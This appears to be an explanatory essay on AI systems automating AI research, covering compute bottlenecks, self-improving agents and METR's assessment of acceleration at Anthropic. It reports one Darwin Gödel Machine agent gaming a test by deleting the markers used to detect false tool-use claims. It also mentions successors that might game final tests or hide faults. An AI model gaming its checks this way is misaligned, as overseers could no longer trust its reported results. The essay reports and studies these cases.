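These estimates assume that more artificial researchers can keep making progress with the same computers. But they need computing power for experiments as well as for thinking. Thorstad points out that if one-tenth of a process cannot be sped up, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. Experiments could therefore limit AI research, as factory time limits chip design.

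This comparison assumes that thinking cannot replace any of the experiments. But researchers with more time to think might choose better experiments, or run smaller ones that use less computing power. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, unlimited labour can in principle make up for a fixed amount of computing power. If it is below 1, fixed computing power limits the speed-up, however many artificial researchers a company has.

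The maximum speed-up depends heavily on the exact elasticity. In a standard economic formula that gives labour and computing power equal weight at the start, research can become at most twice as fast with an elasticity of 0.5, 16 times as fast with 0.8, and 512 times as fast with 0.9. A small error in the estimate can therefore turn a modest predicted speed-up into an enormous one.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity in 2025 using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and the result depended on how large they assumed useful experiments have to be. In their main calculation it was about 2.6, which would mean that computing power was no barrier. They then assumed that experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models, so that a company needs more computing power each year to run the same number of experiments. The estimate fell to about zero,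 which would mean that extra researchers were almost useless without more computing power.

Those who expect rapid acceleration think that many experiments can be small. Davidson argued in 2025 that more efficient software would also let researchers run more experiments on the same computers, and that estimates from other industries probably exaggerate the bottleneck. But a 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues suggests that some of the most important advances show their full value only in large systems. Earlier researchers had estimated that AI training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could attribute less than a hundredfold gain to improvements that work equally well at small scale. Most of the gain they could explain came from replacing an older kind of neural network with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The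 transformer's advantage grows with computing power. If future advances are like this, artificial researchers limited to small experiments could easily miss them.

Past records cannot easily show whether researchers or computing power limits progress, because AI companies have usually hired more researchers and bought more computers at the same time. A company could separate the two effects by giving several teams the same computers but different numbers of artificial researchers, then testing each team's improvements on a large model. If a team with ten times as many researchers progressed hardly any faster, computing power would be the bottleneck.

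To estimate r, the company would also have to let its AI systems improve their own software for several generations without adding computers, and record how long each generation took. Each doubling of efficiency should take less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI developers to report their generation times, particularly for pre-training and for later training on tasks with checkable answers.

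## What AI systems have shown so far

AI developers already use AI systems to write training code, run experiments and suggest what to try next. This is assisted succession, in which people and AI systems build the next model together. In unassisted succession, an AI system would build its successor alone, using computers, code and data that people had supplied beforehand. Evidence that AI helps its developers does not show that it could build a successor alone.

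### Learning without a better teacher

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by training its neural network to match the results of its own searches. The network looked at a position, suggested moves and estimated each side's chances. A search program then used the network to explore about 800 continuations, and usually found a better move than the network's first suggestion. Training brought the network's suggestions closer to the moves the search had chosen, so the next search started from better suggestions. David Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and played 44 million games against itself in nine hours.

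Each version could therefore train a stronger one, which supports the chain claim for one narrow skill. But people designed the network and the learning method, and neither changed. AlphaZero's rating also rose much more slowly in the last hours of training than in the first.

Most work has no clear winner, so a teacher has to judge it. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a weak model could teach a stronger one. They trained a small model, roughly at the level of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, to answer questions about language. It then answered new questions, making many mistakes, and the much stronger GPT-4 learned from its answers. Burns and colleagues also trained GPT-4 on correct answers to see how well it could do, and calculated how much of the gap the weak teacher had closed:

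share of gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

On the language tasks, GPT-4 trained on the small model's answers recovered about half the gap between the small model's score and the score GPT-4 reached when trained on correct answers. For example, if those scores were 60 and 90 per cent, GPT-4 trained on the small model's answers would score about 75 per cent. The share recovered rose to nearly 80 per cent when the training also reinforced GPT-4's own confident answers. The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot replies people prefer.

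GPT-4 had already learned most of the necessary skills from human text, and the small model had played no part in making it. But the experiment refutes one objection to the one-step claim, that a student must inherit all its teacher's mistakes.

Training models on the output of earlier models can also make each generation worse. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained the next on text generated by the first, and so on. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval builders had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Rare things disappear first. If a word makes up 1 in 1,000 words of the original text, a 1,000-word sample has about a 37 per cent chance of missing it. A model trained only on text without the word will not produce it, so the word will also be missing from the text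 used to train later models.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that keeping the old data limits how much the error grows. In a simple statistical model, if each generation's data replaces the last, the error due to noise is ten times as large after ten generations as after the first. If the data accumulates instead, the error is about 1.55 times as large (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/100), and it never exceeds 1.65 times, however many generations follow.

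Keeping the old data stops the decline, but making a model better than its maker takes something more, and checking the new data can provide it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model that wrote many solutions to each mathematics problem it was given. A program compared the final answers with the known ones, and training made the model more likely to produce the kinds of solution that had succeeded. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model's score on a difficult American school competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. This supports the one-step claim for work with checkable answers, though people had supplied the problems and the answers.

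### Programs that rewrite part of the system

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, used language models to improve part of the process that produces language models. An engineer marks the part of a program that needs improving and writes an evaluator, a second program that scores each version. Google's Gemini models generate changes, the evaluator tests them, and AlphaEvolve keeps the best versions as examples for later rounds. According to Google, AlphaEvolve made one operation in Gemini's training 23 per cent faster, which cut the total training time by 1 per cent. The operation must have taken about a twentieth of that time.

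A better Gemini can improve AlphaEvolve, so this was a feedback loop, though a weak one. DeepMind described the gains as moderate and said the feedback took months. The Gemini models did not change while AlphaEvolve was using them, and engineers chose the problems and wrote the evaluators.

Other researchers let an AI agent rewrite the very code that does the rewriting. An agent here is a language model together with a program that gives it instructions and tools. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gödel Agent*, describe an ordinary self-improving agent as a policy π, which is its way of solving problems, and a fixed procedure I that changes the policy according to its score r:

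new π = I(π, r)

Their own agent can change the procedure as well:

new π, new I = I(π, I, r, goal)

The agent reads its code from the computer's memory, tests its current policy, uses a language model to generate changes and writes them into memory. It then starts again with the new code.

When this agent had to solve problems with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, it scored 64.2 per cent on a set of school mathematics problems in several languages. GPT-3.5 scored 28.0 per cent with step-by-step reasoning alone and 53.4 per cent with an earlier automatic method of designing agents. On graduate-level science questions, however, the agent scored 34.9 per cent and the earlier method 34.6, a difference well within the margin of error. Better instructions may help a model use what it knows but help much less when it lacks the knowledge. An unrestricted version scored far higher on both tests, but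 it could also call on other language models, so its scores do not isolate the effect of rewriting the code.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces the proofs required by Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with tests. It keeps an archive of coding agents. In each round it picks one, has it edit a copy of its own code, and tests the copy on programming tasks. The archive includes agents that work but have mediocre scores, because a change that looks unhelpful may lead to a better agent later. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of a set of real software problems, up from 20 per cent at the start.

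Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the agent that did the editing never improved, and that version performed worse. This is some of the best evidence for the chain claim, because it suggests that better agents were better at making further improvements. But the improvements were all in the program around the language model, while the model itself and the rule for choosing which agent to edit next stayed the same.

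In another test, the researchers asked the system to stop an agent from falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score without behaving any better, by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect these claims.

### Experiments with a goal set by people

By 2026 AI systems could run much larger parts of a research project. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, gives the company's own results for a test it repeats with every new version of its AI model, Claude. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

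Anthropic warns that these figures depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. If a program takes 52 minutes and wastes 51 of them, an engineer who removes the waste makes it 52 times as fast. Nobody could repeat that gain on the improved program. AlphaEvolve worked on code already used to train Gemini, and its improvement cut training time by only 1 per cent. Anthropic's test is therefore good evidence that Claude has overtaken people at one job in AI development, but it does not show how much Claude could speed up the training of its own successor.

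Anthropic's other main example was an experiment on the problem Burns and colleagues had studied, how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers recovered roughly 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents then proposed ideas, tested them and shared their findings with one another, recovering 97 per cent at a cost of about $18,000 in computing.

The agents worked for 800 hours in total, about ten times as long as the researchers if each researcher worked a 40-hour week. People also chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to the larger models that Anthropic uses in its products. But the agents designed every experiment themselves, which AlphaZero and AlphaEvolve could not do. This supports the one-step claim for a kind of research that a program can score.

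Anthropic also tried to test Claude's research judgement. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the person had the better idea. The best model in November 2025 won 51 per cent of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

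The researchers had chosen badly in all these cases, so their choices were easy to improve on. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time. If a quarter of a researcher's choices were bad and the rest were good, Mythos Preview would have the better idea about 31 per cent of the time, so a laboratory that always followed its advice would usually do worse than one that followed the researcher's.

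*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a July 2026 paper by Kirgis and colleagues, reports less favourable results. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. Repeating one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to tell how often agents fail, but they help explain Anthropic's result. Anthropic's agents had a numerical score to improve, whereas a researcher with an open-ended question must also decide what would count as a convincing answer.

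### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly exaggerates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

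It also asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without AI. The median answer was about 4 times as much, which Anthropic thought was somewhat too high. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a much lower guess, that AI helped about as much as if everyone worked 1.55 times as fast. Redwood had little confidence in that figure but thought that well-informed Anthropic employees would put the speed-up closer to 1.5 than to 4.

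Surveys of this kind are weak evidence. In a May review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample, its imprecise questions and the way it framed them. METR had also found that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds up their work.

In September Anthropic began publishing a different measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, reports that Claude leads a task when it does most of it from a general instruction, under human supervision. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August. About 90 per cent reached at least the level of "collaboration", in which Claude does large pieces of work under close direction. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that Claude led 1 per cent in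 March, and that none of the measured work was fully autonomous.

Anthropic reported the 26 per cent figure itself and used its own models to rate the work. Even if the ratings are accurate, the index measures Claude's share of the work, which can differ from its share of the progress. If Claude leads a hundred routine tasks while a person makes the one decision that determines whether the next model is any good, the index will be very high even though the model still depends on that person.

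Waiting for people may be slowing AI agents down. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, Anthropic found that its agents spend around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for people to give instructions, make decisions or approve work. An agent that works for only 20 per cent of a session could do up to five times as much if it never had to wait. But the figure doesn't show whether agents would make that much more progress, because they may still need people and might spend the extra time on the wrong thing without them.

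Almost all the useful evidence comes from AI companies, which choose what to release. Researchers outside the companies want better measurements. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose that companies track how much of their research budget goes on computers and other capital rather than on staff, and whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out.

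### Has progress become faster?

The most detailed outside study so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining the company's data on training, computing power and staff, as well as test results from unreleased models. It also interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

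The estimate depends heavily on the method. The figures below come from METR's study as described in The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) and Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

| Method | Speed-up | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores | 1.9 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) | The Indian Express |
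| METR's overall range | about 1.3 to 3 | Infobae |
| Different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 | Lorica |
| Models from other companies included | 1.4 | Lorica |

In informal polls, employees estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times, though METR treated this as very weak evidence. The polls and the benchmarks could both be roughly right, because waiting for training runs and experiments limits a laboratory as factory time limits chip design. If waiting originally took half the development time, staff who worked 12 times as fast would make development only about 1.85 times as fast.

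METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. METR also gave reasons the total might be wrong. The benchmarks cover work that is easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement in other work, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. But the estimate would be too low as a guide to the future if further automation speeds up research again.

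Other researchers cannot fully check any of this, because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the missing details could help other developers go faster.

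Anthropic had been more cautious in September, when its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. The two findings are close, because if the total speed-up is 1.9 and AI caused 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, then AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, not far below the twofold mark. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

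Ramez Naam, who had earlier described Intel as a self-improving superintelligence, read the laboratories' data very differently. In his September essay "Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?", he argued that OpenAI's results on real research tasks were flat. It came before METR's study, which included unreleased Anthropic models. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could reasonably have seen one jump, with Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule out that interpretation. They make it less likely for Anthropic's benchmark scores, but a model can improve quickly on benchmarks and still make little progress on real research tasks like those Naam discussed.

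Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. Their conclusion is compatible with a twofold speed-up. Suppose every month of progress that comes from people and new computers also improves the AI tools enough to bring half a month of extra progress. That half-month brings a further quarter, and so on:

1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2 months

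Progress is twice as fast as it would be without the loop, but if people stopped contributing, it would soon die away, like the reaction in a uranium pile below its critical size. Progress would sustain itself only if each month of it led to at least one more month of progress.

METR's result is therefore good evidence that AI is speeding up an assisted chain at one company. It is much weaker evidence that the chain will keep speeding up, because the pace could double once and then stay constant. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but it was not confident in this conclusion and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the study.

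### A successor made by AI alone

None of these results shows an AI creating a more intelligent successor without human help. People chose the goals for AlphaEvolve and for Anthropic's research agents, and the Darwin Gödel Machine could not change its underlying model. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mostly assisted them, although METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. According to McCandlish's statement, METR found that AI cannot yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

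A measured speed-up does not show how close a laboratory is to full recursive self-improvement. thezvi remarks that a naive extrapolation puts it less than a year away. But an assistant could make a team ten times as fast and still be unable to do the last essential part of the work, just as a calculator can save an engineer months of arithmetic but cannot design a bridge. Anthropic replies that most progress comes from many small improvements, which Claude is already good at, and that research judgement may be another skill that AI systems lack at first and later acquire. That may be right, but only an experiment in which the AI works without human help would show whether the small improvements are enough.

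In such an experiment, a developer would give a model a fixed amount of computing power, all the code and data that existed on a certain date, and a deadline. The model would have to produce a successor that outperformed it across a wide range of tasks. It would choose the research questions, run the experiments, train the successor and decide when it was finished. People could stop the process if it became dangerous, but they could not answer questions, fix faults or suggest ideas. Using existing human work would not count as help, since human researchers also build on the work of others.

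An outside group should write the final tests and keep them secret until the successor is finished. The tests should include work that has no automatic score, which experts would judge without knowing which model produced it. Otherwise the model might train its successor specifically for the tests, or find a way round them as one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents did.

The developer would also have to rerun its existing training method with the same computing power and no new ideas, because a model could produce a better successor just by repeating that method on more computers. Suppose the original model scores 100, and the rerun and the model working alone each produce a successor that scores 108. The model has made something better than itself, but the improvement came from the human method and the extra computing power. If its successor scored 115 instead, and did so again in several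 trials, the model would have contributed something of its own. Giving a human team the same resources would show how that contribution compared with what people could have done.

This would establish the one-step claim for a machine working alone. Testing the chain claim would require the successor to start again with the same computing power and make a better model than itself, and its successor to do the same. The experiment would also support the acceleration claim if each generation took less time than the last, or made larger gains in the same time.

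The full experiment would be expensive because training a successor to one of today's best models takes a very large training run. Using a small model as the successor would be cheaper, but it would only show that a large model can design a better small model, which could still be less capable than its maker. Developers could learn something by removing human help one part at a time. For example, they could let agents choose the research questions for half of a set of projects, let people choose them for the rest, and compare the results. If the agents' projects progressed almost as fast, human judgement would matter less than Naam and Kirgis et al. suggest.

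Developers may also have good reasons not to run full recursive self-improvement, since it would remove the people who might notice that a successor had inherited a fault or learned to hide one. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express. The company says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that rapid self-improvement is not necessarily something to pursue.
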